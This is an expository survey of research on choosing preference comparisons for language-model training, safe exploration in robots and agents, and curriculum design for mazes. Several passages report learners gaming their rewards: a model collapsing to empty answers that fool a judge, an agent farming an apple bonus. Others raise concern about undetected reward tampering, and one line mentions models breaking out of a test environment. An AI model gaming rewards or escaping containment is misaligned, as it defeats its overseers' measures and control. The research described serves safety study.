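*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from selecting which pairs of answers to compare. The study used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model's implied reward for an answer depends on how much more likely training has made that answer.

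Their selection rule first picks the prompts for which the model's answers are least predictable, then picks the pairs of answers to those prompts with the largest gap in implied reward. Oh and colleagues compared this rule with choosing pairs at random on four models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models for harmlessness, helpfulness or following instructions, using labels from various automated judges.

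A trained model's win rate was how often a judge preferred its answers to those of the starting model. Training on random pairs gave a higher average win rate than training on selected pairs in 17 of 27 combinations of model, judge and task, including all six with a judge from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. When GPT-5 itself judged a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate was 54.7% with random pairs and 49.0% with selected pairs, so training on selected pairs left the model no better than at the start.

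Selection also made each cycle of collecting labels and updating the model take about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. The extra time might not matter much with human raters, because three minutes on one processor could cost less than the labels it saves, but here selection saved no labels.

The win rates could be badly misleading. In one run, Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with a judge called Beaver. The average answer shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 training steps, and after 500 steps all sixteen sampled answers were empty. Meanwhile, the win rate rose from 50% to over 70%. Empty answers are harmless, but a model that produces nothing else is useless. With a weaker judge, a Llama model learned to answer a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election.

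Selecting pairs seemed to protect Gemma-2B, the most fragile model, from such collapses. In harmlessness training with the Beaver judge, it lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on standard tests of ability when trained on random pairs, and nothing when trained on selected pairs. With the weaker judge, the losses were 12.4 and 0.4 points. However, these are averages over only three runs, and the spread is very large. The 9.6-point loss is consistent with one run losing nearly 30 points and the other two almost nothing. If a third of runs collapse however pairs are chosen, three runs will all avoid collapse by luck about 30% of the time.

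Selecting pairs did not give the same protection on the instruction-following task. Three combinations of model and judge lost more than 9 points on average with random pairs, and three did with selected pairs. The Llama model with the weaker judge collapsed only with selected pairs. So selection may make some kinds of training more stable, but Oh and colleagues' results give little reason to rely on it.

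### Why both results can hold

The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect the value of choosing pairs.

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of trained model | 9 billion parameters | About 2 to 7 billion |
| Training prompts | 200,000 | 10,000 per task |
| Main baseline | Offline training | Online training with random pairs |
| Source of rewards | Separate reward model | The language model itself |
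| Uncertainty estimate | Disagreement among 100 networks | Unpredictability of the model's answers |
| Selected pair | Most disputed | Largest expected gap |

Much of the contrast comes from the baseline. Oh and colleagues drew their random pairs from the current version of the model, so their baseline already had the advantage of online training. That makes it more like the online method in the DeepMind study than the offline one. The two studies therefore conflict only on the effect of selecting pairs instead of drawing them at random, and the factor of ten includes more than that effect.

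The selection rules also favor nearly opposite kinds of pairs. In the coffee-stain example, the average reward gap is 3 for A and D, 3 for C and D, and 0 for A and C. A rule that selects the largest gap would pair D, the off-topic answer, with A or C, although both reward models already predict that D will lose. It would never select A and C. Such a rule can still be useful when the learner is confidently wrong, because the person's choice then produces a large correction. But if the learner is usually right about large gaps, it could have predicted most of the choices people make.

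The lack of a separate reward model may also matter. Asghari and colleagues tried training without one and could not get competitive results. Another explanation, from Oh and colleagues, is that modern language models already know so much that any varied set of comparisons is enough to adjust their behaviour. If so, choosing comparisons should help larger models even less, but the largest gain so far came from the largest model in either study. One could test these explanations by using the disagreement rule in Oh and colleagues' experiments and the largest-gap rule in the DeepMind ones.

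### Which uncertainty is worth reducing

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that many methods ask about the pair whose reward gap is most uncertain, even when it is clear which answer is better. In the coffee-stain example, the two models' estimates of the gap differ by 4 points both for C and D and for A and C. The estimates for C and D are 1 and 5, so C is better either way, but the estimates for A and C are −2 and 2, so either answer could be better.

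Zhao and Jun's simpler rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error. If the two models' estimates are taken as the ends of the range, the margin is 2 for both pairs, so the result is 2 − 3 = −1 for C and D, and 2 − 0 = 2 for A and C. The learner asks people to compare the pair with the largest result. A negative result means the gap is larger than the margin of error, so it is already clear which answer people prefer.

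Zhao and Jun also prove that this can make a large difference. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small reward gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. A common rule based only on the margin of error spreads its queries almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels to get every preference right. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about d + 1/ε², because it stops querying the easy pairs early. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

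This comparison assumes that every preference matters equally, including the one between two nearly equal answers. For training a language model, it might be better to leave that pair unresolved, since the worse answer is worse by only ε. The information-gain rule would also tend to avoid the pair once the learner had enough data to show that the two answers were about equally good.

Always asking about apparent ties can also keep the system from learning about other pairs. In one of Zhao and Jun's simulations, 40 of 100 pairs were close, and those 40 all differed in the same respect. A rule that always chose the pair with the smallest estimated gap concentrated on them and learned little about the other 60, so it did much worse than random selection. It failed in much the same way as Dasgupta's learner, which asked only about cases near its provisional cut-off.

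Zhao and Jun tested their rule on a public dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic. Reward models trained on the comparisons it chose predicted people's preferences more accurately than those trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four other rules. They then used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two independent reward models scored the picks. The new rule's picks scored higher on average than those of every alternative, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

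A learner can also go wrong before it selects anything, by writing answers that do not allow a useful comparison. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies algorithms that favour answers that might be very good. In its example, one answer is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. The algorithm measures its uncertainty relative to a benchmark, which is mostly the good answer. If it has not yet tried the good answer, its uncertainty about how far the other two differ from that answer stays high, so it favours those two. It then draws both sides of the next comparison from them, which gives no information about how either compares with the good answer.

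Li and Yan prove that this algorithm has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck in this way. The time it stays stuck grows exponentially with the ratio between the largest possible reward and the penalty for departing from the starting model. If the ratio is 10, it stays stuck for about 11,000 comparisons. Always including an answer from the starting model doesn't solve the problem, because if those answers are bad, they nearly always lose and the comparisons provide little information. Li and Yan's solution is to compare an answer from the latest version of the model with one from the version just before it. Their proof covers a small set of possible answers to a single prompt, which is far simpler than a language model.

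Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead track how well past comparisons have covered each kind of difference between answers. Training then gives the model an extra incentive to explore the poorly covered kinds. They report better results than several earlier methods.

How well the learner estimates its uncertainty matters too. Zhou and Biyik tested five ways of estimating it on twelve simulated control tasks, such as walking and twirling a pen. Each learner could ask 60 questions, and simulated raters gave the wrong answer about 5–15% of the time. The score was the area under the learning curve, which is higher when a learner improves quickly and ends with a good reward model.

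| Uncertainty estimate | Gain from selected over random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer's settings | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Zhou and Biyik's method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Selecting queries clearly helped the ensemble but did not help dropout. Zhou and Biyik's own method, which tracks uncertainty in a simplified version of the network, gained so little from selection that the difference could be chance. With selected queries, it still beat the ensemble by 0.05. Selection contributed only 0.01 of its score, so even with random queries it would have beaten the ensemble's selected queries by about 0.04. In these tasks, a better way of learning from each answer improved the score more than selecting questions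 for the ensemble did. Oh and colleagues explain their own result similarly.

These results come from selecting queries by information gain. When Zhou and Biyik selected by disagreement or plain unpredictability instead, the selected queries no longer helped their method. The policies they trained with the reward models also performed about equally well, even though the reward models clearly differed in how accurately they predicted preferences. A saving in labels is therefore most convincing when it is visible in the trained system's behaviour, as in the DeepMind study.

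Selection has also worked well for questions with objectively correct answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, trained a model to find the first mistake in a mathematical solution. They requested labels only when the model was unsure or the members of its ensemble disagreed. With half the labels, the model was as accurate as one trained on all 100,000 solutions. It also beat random selection with the same amount of labelling. The labels came from a larger language model, so the method saved computation rather than people's time.

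### Raters who get tired

The simulated rater in the DeepMind study also scored the finished models. Asghari and colleagues used 1,000 separate prompts, which avoids the bias of testing on selected cases, but they did not use a separate judge. If the language model learned to exploit a flaw in the simulated rater, its win rate would go up. The simulator is much larger than Gemma and probably hard to fool as completely as Beaver was. Still, it would be useful to check the results with people or an unrelated reward model, as Zhao and Jun did with two independent judges.

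The simulator also makes the learner's task easier because it chooses between answers exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula prescribes, and the learner's reward model assumes the same formula. The model's assumption about how its teacher makes mistakes is therefore correct. Real people may make mistakes for reasons unrelated to the gap in quality between the answers. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) lists fatigue, emotions and having no way to express uncertainty among the causes of bad labels.

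Selecting pairs could make these problems better or worse. People may find it easier to choose between "positive" and "Neutral" than between two versions of the same answer. But in another of Asghari and colleagues' examples, about a 1933 order against hoarding gold, the least disputed pair was two almost identical sentences. The most disputed pair was two explanations, each several sentences long, that supported the same conclusion in different ways. These would take much longer to compare carefully. The information-gain formula does not account for the extra reading, because it calculates how easy a question is only from the difference in reward.

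A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. If selected pairs took people three times as long to judge, needing a tenth as many labels would reduce the total judging time only about threefold. If people also made mistakes on 25% of these pairs instead of 10%, each answer would carry 0.19 bits of information instead of 0.53, so the learner would need nearly three times as many answers. Together, these effects would cancel almost the entire saving. Experiments with a simulated rater that never slows down or loses concentration cannot show that the real effects are smaller.

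Some experiments use labels from real people, with mixed results. Zhao and Jun's rule beat random selection on Anthropic's human comparisons. But when Zhou and Biyik repeated their control tasks with labels from a crowd of annotators, none of the five methods did better with selected queries than with random ones, and none learned to predict the labels well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators wanted different things, which a single reward function cannot represent.

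*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, such as mistakes from inattention or unclear instructions, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experiences. Suppose half of all people like long explanations of coffee stains and half prefer short ones. A learner that asks people to compare the two will get contradictory answers and eventually conclude that they are equally good, although nearly everyone has a clear preference. Asking more people the same question would only make it more confident of this conclusion. To learn that preferences differ, it would need to know who gave each answer.

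In both of these experiments, people had labelled the data before the learner selected anything. The experiments can therefore show whether selection works despite human mistakes and disagreements, but not whether a long series of selected questions causes more of them. Researchers could test this by giving people a mixture of selected and random pairs without telling them which is which, and repeating some pairs later in the session. The time people take and how often they answer a repeated pair differently would show whether selected pairs are harder or more tiring.

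Such an experiment could also show whether the selection sways people. Unlike the child who chose between two parents, the disagreement rule doesn't aim for a particular answer, so there is no reason to expect it to favour pairs that push people in one direction. But Asghari and colleagues suggest also letting an AI frame the comparison, for example by writing an argument for one answer, which a person then checks. This could help people judge answers that are too complex to compare unaided. It would also let the learner influence what people read before they decide, and they may accept a persuasive argument for the worse answer.

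## Trying things out without doing harm

A language model can write sixteen answers and show a rater only two, and the other fourteen do no harm. Learners that act in the world can rarely try things out this safely. For example, a device that stimulates nerves might have to cause pain to find out which settings are painful. Researchers have tried two main ways to limit the harm. A learner can show a person its possible actions and ask about them before acting, or it can restrict itself to actions that its past measurements imply are safe.

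### Asking about imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed ReQueST, a method for getting human feedback before a learner acts. The learner first fits a world model to recordings of past behaviour so that it can predict the results of a sequence of actions. It uses this model to generate imagined behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The labels train a reward model, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the reward model. The learner acts for real only after that, using the world model to predict where each plan leads and the reward model to score it.

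The learner composes behaviour according to four criteria. In a driving game, each led to a different kind of clip.

| What the learner looks for | Purpose | Typical clip in the driving game |
|---|---|---|
| Most disagreement within an ensemble of reward models | Get labels that are likely to change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | Find behaviour that the reward model overrates | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
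| Lowest predicted reward | Collect examples of danger | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Least similarity to anything already labelled | Cover new ground while uncertainty estimates are still poor | The car stands still |

Searching for the highest predicted reward catches mistakes early. If the reward model wrongly predicts a high reward for something, a learner that maximises reward will probably find it eventually, and it is much better for a person to see it first in an imagined clip. In the driving game, however, searching for the lowest predicted reward helped most, because unsafe situations were rare unless the learner looked for them.

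The clearest test of safety used a square map with a goal near one corner and a trap near the opposite one. The learner started near the goal during training and near the trap afterwards. Learners that could query only places they had visited learned nothing about the trap, and 75% of their later attempts failed. The ReQueST learner could query any position on the map. It learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting any, and it never entered the trap. Its reward model had at first predicted a higher reward for going past the goal, towards the trap, than for reaching it. The highest-reward queries exposed this error, and the answers corrected it.

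The conditions of this test favoured ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues gave the learner the correct rules of movement, so its world model could not mislead it, and a program that knew the true rewards answered the queries. Even so, when the learner started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than asking about real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. In the driving game, the learner had to learn its world model from recordings of random driving, which would be dangerous to collect with a real car. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations instead. They also point out that one world model can serve many tasks, so the harm from any accidents would be spread across them.

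### Questions that nobody can answer

Letting a learner invent its own questions went wrong in Baum and Lang's 1992 handwriting network, which produced images people could not label. They had earlier used invented queries to learn artificial functions, including some on which ordinary training got stuck at about 90% accuracy after 150 hours of computing. A program labeled those queries, and it could label any input. With handwriting, people had to supply the labels, and a typical query was a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, which is usually not a digit at all. Binary search over a row of 1,000 positions avoids this problem because the point halfway between two positions is another position.

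ReQueST tries to avoid such questions by also scoring how realistic the imagined behaviour is. The learner looks for the sequence τ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where J is the score on one of the four criteria, p is how likely the world model considers the sequence, and λ sets how much realism counts. With λ at 0, the learner may ask about anything it can compose. A very large λ restricts it to things the world model would expect to see.

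The best value of λ depended on the task. On the map with the trap, λ had to be 0, because a realistic path from the training start would not have reached the trap. For handwritten digits, an intermediate value worked best. In the driving game, the clips were incomprehensible even with a high λ, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each clip from a real recorded image and make every later image follow from the world model's predictions.

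These measures make clips easier to understand but not necessarily accurate. The realism score comes from the world model itself, so it can't reveal that model's errors. Suppose a world model was trained without any examples of ice and predicts that a car will brake on it as usual. The clip would look realistic, and a person would rightly approve of the braking it shows, but the real car would slide off the road.

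### Over 900 falls

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with real people and a world model that had to predict images of a three-dimensional arena. The arena contained two apples in the open and a third behind a gate that opened when the learner stepped on a button. One version had no walls, so the learner could fall off the edge.

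Twenty contractors each spent eight hours steering through the arena, with instructions to explore as much as possible without falling. Their 15,000 recordings trained the world model. One contractor then spent ten hours scoring imagined clips by drawing a curve that rose as the learner approached an apple and dropped sharply near the edge. The first clips showed random actions. For later ones, Rahtz and colleagues used two of the four criteria, showing the behaviour with the highest or lowest predicted reward.

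An ordinary reinforcement learner fell off more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and all of them were mistakes by the contractors. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with a fall and repeated the whole process to find out whether the learner had needed those examples. The new learner was about as safe, so more careful contractors could probably have brought the number of falls in training close to zero.

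The safer learner was also less capable, eating two of the three apples on average while the ordinary learner ate all three. One reason could be the world model, in which apples flickered in and out of view and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours.

In another version, the distance between two red blocks determined an ordinary learner's reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The learner pushed them apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and barely learned to collect apples. The ReQueST learner got its rewards from a model of people's judgements, so moving the blocks did not raise its reward. It was the only learner that could do the task, although it still bumped into the blocks fairly often when the arena was small.

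The world model could also show danger where there was none, because it placed the blocks in arbitrary positions if they were not visible at the start. Rahtz and colleagues therefore always started the learner where it was likely to see them. They told the contractors to give a score of 0 whenever a clip was too blurred to make out. This was a sensible answer to Baum and Lang's problem, since people did not have to guess. But a harmless view with no apples also scored 0, so a danger that the world model had blurred would have counted as harmless.

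Some of the learner's mistakes came from a hand-written rule rather than the world model. Rahtz and colleagues had added a bonus for eating an apple, which the learner received when the predicted reward rose above a certain level and then suddenly dropped. The learner sometimes collected this bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, and then looking back to do it again. Asking people about imagined clips did not prevent this, because the rule, not their scores, awarded the bonus.

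Rahtz and colleagues also chose the settings for their reward model by testing the resulting learners in the actual arena. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real application, where each trial could cause the harm the method is meant to prevent. Their world model was not accurate enough over a whole episode to be used for these tests instead. The count of falls in training therefore makes the method look somewhat more self-sufficient than it was.

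### Staying within a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm called SafeOpt. It looks for the best setting of something, such as the electrodes that stimulate an injured spinal cord, without ever trying a setting whose performance is below a threshold h. It needs to start from at least one setting known to be safe, and it needs a limit L on how much performance can change between neighbouring settings.

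Measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt keeps a range of plausible values for the performance of each setting. If ℓ(x) is the lower end of the range at setting x, another setting x′ counts as safe when

$$\ell(x)-L\,|x-x'|\ \ge\ h.$$

Suppose the lower bound is 8 at setting 10, the threshold is 5, and L is 1, which means performance can fall by at most 1 per step. Performance must then be at least 5 at every setting within three steps, so the learner may try settings 7 to 13. If it tries 13 and finds a lower bound of 9, it may go up to 17. In this way the safe set grows outward from the starting point.

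A learner that always tried the most promising safe setting could get stuck, because settings at the edge of the safe set are often mediocre and it might never measure them. SafeOpt instead looks at the settings that might be best and those that might enlarge the safe set, and tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain. In simulations, this found better settings than always trying the most promising safe one. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on data from rats with spinal injuries, where an ordinary optimiser soon chose unsafe stimulation, while SafeOpt very rarely did.

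If its assumptions hold, SafeOpt has a high probability of never trying an unsafe setting, and it eventually comes close to the best setting it can reach safely, which may not be the best overall. For example, if performance drops below the safety threshold of 5 between settings 20 and 25, a learner that starts at setting 10 can never reach setting 30, even if it is far better.

Choosing too small an L may lead the learner to try unsafe settings. If L is really 2 in the example, performance at setting 13 could be as low as 2, and the learner should have stayed between settings 8.5 and 11.5. A larger L is safer but lets the learner try fewer settings, only 9 to 11 if L = 3. *PACSBO* (2024) describes the same trade-off for a related measure of smoothness.

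The lower bound can also be wrong. SafeOpt and its variants have tuned robot controllers and deep brain stimulation, but Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of calculated its bounds with a rule of thumb, which invalidates the guarantee. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that the usual rule sets the bound a fixed number of standard deviations, typically two, below the estimate. In their simulations, such rules led to safety violations even on fairly easy problems. Proven bounds exist, but they require a limit on the same measure of smoothness that *PACSBO* discusses, and engineers currently can't derive one from what they know about a machine.

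Their alternative uses only L and the largest possible measurement error. A reading of 9 that is off by at most 1 gives a lower bound of 8, without any statistics. They argue that engineers can often get L from physics or a detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that L is usually unknown and about as hard to estimate as the quantity it replaces. Who is right probably depends on the application: an engineer may well know how quickly a motor can respond to a change in voltage, but it is hard to see how anyone would get a reliable L for a patient's pain.

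### What someone has to know beforehand

ReQueST needs enough safe recordings to cover the situations the learner will face before it starts, and SafeOpt needs a safe setting to start from. Safe recordings are easy to get when anyone can do the task, as in the arena with the apples. Rahtz and colleagues mention helicopter flight as a harder case, because only a few experts can do it safely, and aerobatics would require recordings of aerobatic manoeuvres.

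Both methods also need someone who can recognise harm before it happens. In ReQueST, this person looks at an imagined clip. In SafeOpt, they have to choose a measurement and a threshold that separate safe settings from harmful ones. The measurement in the rat data was muscle activity, so the threshold could prevent pain only if painful settings also produced weak muscle responses.

Both methods have difficulty with sudden harm. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor. There is almost nothing between a safe grip and a broken cup, so a person cannot mark a region of near-danger for the robot to avoid. SafeOpt would also struggle, because a tiny change in grip can break the cup, and no useful value of L allows for such an abrupt change in outcome. Practising with plastic cups would help only if what the robot learned carried over to porcelain.

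Harm that people can't recognise at all is an even harder problem. Rahtz and colleagues worry that future systems could tamper with their own rewards in ways people would not notice. A person could then watch an accurate clip of the tampering and approve of it.

### Race cars with a cautious driver

Recent work on robots still needs a safe starting policy but makes better use of it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the learner a cautious policy to fall back on, which can be trained in a simulator or on old data. Before each action, the learner adds the safety penalties from the run so far to a pessimistic estimate of the penalties it would incur by taking the action and then letting the cautious policy finish. If the total is within a set limit, the learner takes the action. With a limit of 10 and penalties of 4 so far, an action with an estimate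 of 5 goes ahead, but an estimate of 7 makes the cautious policy take over.

This method uses uncertainty both to limit exploration and to encourage it. Uncertainty raises the estimated harm of an unfamiliar action, so the action triggers the fallback sooner. It also earns the action a bonus when the learner plans, much as disagreement between reward models prompts queries. The learner therefore looks for unfamiliar actions whose estimated harm is low enough not to trigger the fallback.

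Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car ended up earning about twice as much reward as the cautious policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a similar car but no fallback. Their learner considers several models of how the car might behave, and its policy must satisfy the safety limit in every one, which is stricter than satisfying it on average. If nine models predict no damage and the tenth predicts damage of 20, the average is only 2, but the tenth model may be the correct one. On the real car, a version that checked only the average did more damage during training, while the full method stayed within the limit in three runs. Vignola and colleagues still had to start from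 recordings of real driving, and they note that no policy can be proven safe without prior knowledge.

"Safe" has a narrower meaning here than in SafeOpt, because both methods limit the expected total cost of a run. In the experiment by Vignola and colleagues, the cost was the energy the car lost in collisions. A policy that usually drives perfectly but occasionally crashes can satisfy such a limit, which may be fine for a toy car but not for a full-sized one. Both groups name stricter limits as future work. Their proofs also depend on reliable uncertainty estimates, but the cars used ensembles of neural networks, whose estimates aren't guaranteed to be reliable. The proofs therefore don't fully cover the results on the cars, though those results are encouraging evidence that the methods work.

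Simpler safeguards may be enough for some robots. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses geometric rules, and the robot replays part of a successful demonstration when it gets stuck. A geometric rule could, for example, keep a robot's gripper inside a box above a table. Such a rule is easy to check and does not depend on a learned model, but someone has to know where the box's boundaries should be.

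### Agents that run commands

A safe set like SafeOpt's is hard to define for language-model agents, which act by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Setting 11 probably behaves much like setting 10, but a command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by one character from one that deletes everything. There is no obvious way to measure distance between commands so that nearby ones have similar effects, as a limit like L requires, so an agent needs some other way to judge an action it has never tried.

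*Look Before You Leap* (2026) encourages agents to explore by prompting them to execute actions and observe the results instead of assuming them, and to keep track of which actions are reversible. This makes sense in a sealed test environment, although OpenAI models broke out of one in July 2026. Elsewhere, an agent that follows this advice may discover only after taking an action that it is irreversible.

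*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gives agents almost the opposite instructions. An agent must quit if it cannot rule out harm from any of its possible next actions, or if it knows too little to judge. It need not quit if a definitely safe action is available or if it can safely gather more information first. The study found that selective quitting makes agents safer. But the agent has to judge what is safe, so quitting offers little protection against dangers it does not recognise.

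*Can You Undo It?* (2026) discusses a list of actions sorted by how easily an agent can undo them. Such a list could supply some of the missing knowledge. An agent might then freely edit a file that has a backup but ask before sending an email. But reversibility is only a rough guide to harm. If an agent makes a private document public, it can easily make it private again, but people may have read it in the meantime.

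*SafeCommit* (2026) comes closest to the method Vignola and colleagues used for their car. It lets an agent act only if the action is safe under every interpretation that is plausible given the agent's memory, its observations and the rules it must follow. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the old version of a report, and the agent remembers two files that fit the description. Deleting either could be a mistake, so the agent must find out more first. But if the agent has forgotten one of the files, only one interpretation remains, and the check would let it delete the other file even if that is the one the user wanted to keep.

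## Designing the mazes an agent practises in

Practising in a simulator avoids most of this harm, since a simulated robot can fall over a thousand times without breaking anything. But someone has to decide what the simulator contains. In a maze, random obstacles rarely form long corridors or dead ends, and designing thousands of mazes by hand would take far too long. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), a program builds the mazes and adapts them to the learner. It picks the start, the goal and the position of each wall. The learner, which sees only a small area in front of it, then has to find the goal.

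### Paying the builder for regret

Rewarding the builder when the learner fails is the obvious way to get challenging mazes, but the builder can then earn its reward by simply walling off the goal. The learner fails whatever it does, so it learns nothing.

Dennis and colleagues propose a method called PAIRED, which adds a rival agent that attempts the same mazes as the learner. The builder's reward is the rival's score minus the learner's. This difference estimates the learner's regret, which is how much better the best possible policy would have done on that maze. The builder and the rival train to increase the difference, and the learner trains to reduce it.

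| Maze | Rival's score | Learner's score | Reward for failure (1 − learner's score) | Reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

If faster solutions score higher, the builder's reward also favours easy mazes at first. Suppose the learner fails two mazes, and the rival scores 0.9 on the shorter one and 0.6 on the longer one. The shorter maze gives the builder a higher reward. Once the learner solves it as well as the rival, the regret there disappears, and the builder has to make a harder maze.

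In theory, the learner ends up with the smallest possible worst-case regret if the three programs reach an equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing its own behaviour. The learner will then solve every solvable maze if any single policy can, as long as the rewards separate success clearly enough from failure. But the programs may never reach an equilibrium, and without one neither result is guaranteed. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method that provably converges, and it beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

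Dennis and colleagues tested their learners on human-designed mazes that the learners had never seen. All the training methods did fairly well on simple layouts, but their results differed widely on the two hardest.

| Training mazes | Success in "Labyrinth" | Success in "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| From a builder paid for failure | 10% | 0% |
| From PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED's learners still failed most of the time, and each figure comes from only 50 attempts. But the builder had no description of a labyrinth to work from, and randomly placed obstacles would hardly ever have formed one.

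### Estimates that favour solved mazes

Later methods often do without a trained builder or a rival. Prioritized Level Replay generates random mazes, estimates the learner's regret on each, and has the learner practise on those with the highest estimates. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the mazes it has saved.

Both methods estimate regret from the learner's predictions of its score. One common estimate, positive value loss, averages how far a run exceeds the learner's predictions and ignores the moments when it falls short. Another subtracts the predicted score from the best score the learner has achieved on that maze.

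Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that these estimates tracked the learner's success rate instead of its regret. The learner's average success rate on the mazes the methods had saved for practice was between 84% and 97%, so much of the practice was on mazes it had already mastered. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, explain why. The learner usually does worse than predicted on a hard maze, and positive value loss ignores results that are worse than predicted. The best-score estimate needs at least one good run, which the learner rarely has on a hard maze.

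Rutherford and colleagues propose to choose mazes by their learnability,

$$p(1-p),$$

where p is the learner's success rate on a maze. Learnability is 0 if the learner always fails or always succeeds, 0.09 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and at most 0.25, when it succeeds half the time. The factor p is the chance of a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. Some adaptive tests use the same expression to judge how informative a question is.

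Rutherford and colleagues' method tries the learner on thousands of random mazes and saves those with the highest learnability for practice. The learner solved the saved mazes 59% of the time on average. To compare methods, the researchers generated 10,000 new solvable mazes, found the ones each learner did worst on, and measured its success on those in fresh attempts, so that earlier bad luck would not count against it.

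With a single simulated robot, all the methods, including training on random mazes, did about equally well on average, but the p(1−p) rule did better on the worst mazes. With four robots in the same maze, the p(1−p) rule clearly beat training on random mazes, while the regret-based methods did not. In a simpler grid world, the rule again helped on the worst mazes but made little difference on mazes that people had designed.

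Rutherford and colleagues also tested a nearly exact measure of regret by removing every unsolvable maze and ranking the rest by the learner's failure rate. This worked about as well as ranking by p(1−p), so regret itself seems to be a good guide, and the problem lies in the estimates. When they left the unsolvable mazes in, the same ranking did poorly because, like the builder rewarded for the learner's failure, it favoured mazes that no learner could solve.

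### Keys, stairs and gaps

The p(1−p) rule soon spread. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted it because of the findings in *No Regrets*, and *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) applied it to questions for language models. But the rule can only be used to select from the tasks available, and random generation may not produce the useful ones.

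Mead and colleagues studied mazes that can contain a door and a key. In most random mazes, the learner can walk around the door and ignore the key. Only a few require the key, and these become harder to find as the mazes get larger, so methods that choose from random mazes fail. They instead trained a builder that adds each part of the maze just before the learner sees it, which makes it easier to tell which parts caused trouble. Their regret estimate compares the learner's final score with the highest score it predicted during the run. If the predicted score rises to 0.8 and the learner then fails, the estimate is high. This builder did much better than earlier methods in large mazes.

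The new estimate can give an unsolvable maze a high score, so Mead and colleagues give zero to any maze the learner has never solved. The p(1−p) rule already does this automatically. Scoring these mazes zero also excludes some that the learner could learn from. If it solves a maze 5% of the time, it has about a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, which would make the maze look impossible.

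*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) also found that regret-based design works in a setting where most random problems are unsolvable and random sampling fails. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) found that random sampling does much better when most tasks are easy. They compared 14 ways of choosing the terrain on which five simulated four-legged robots learned to walk. They tested each robot on four sets of terrain, which made 20 comparisons. The table counts how often a method was the best or not significantly worse than the best.

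| How the method chooses terrain | Times in the top group |
|---|---|
| Raises the difficulty after success and lowers it after poor progress | 13 |
| ACCEL, starting from easy terrain | 11 |
| At random, with mixed difficulty | 7 |
| Replays terrain with high p(1−p) | 5 |
| At random, always easy | 4 |
| PAIRED | 1 |
| Replays terrain with high estimated regret | 0 |
| At random, over the full range | 0 |

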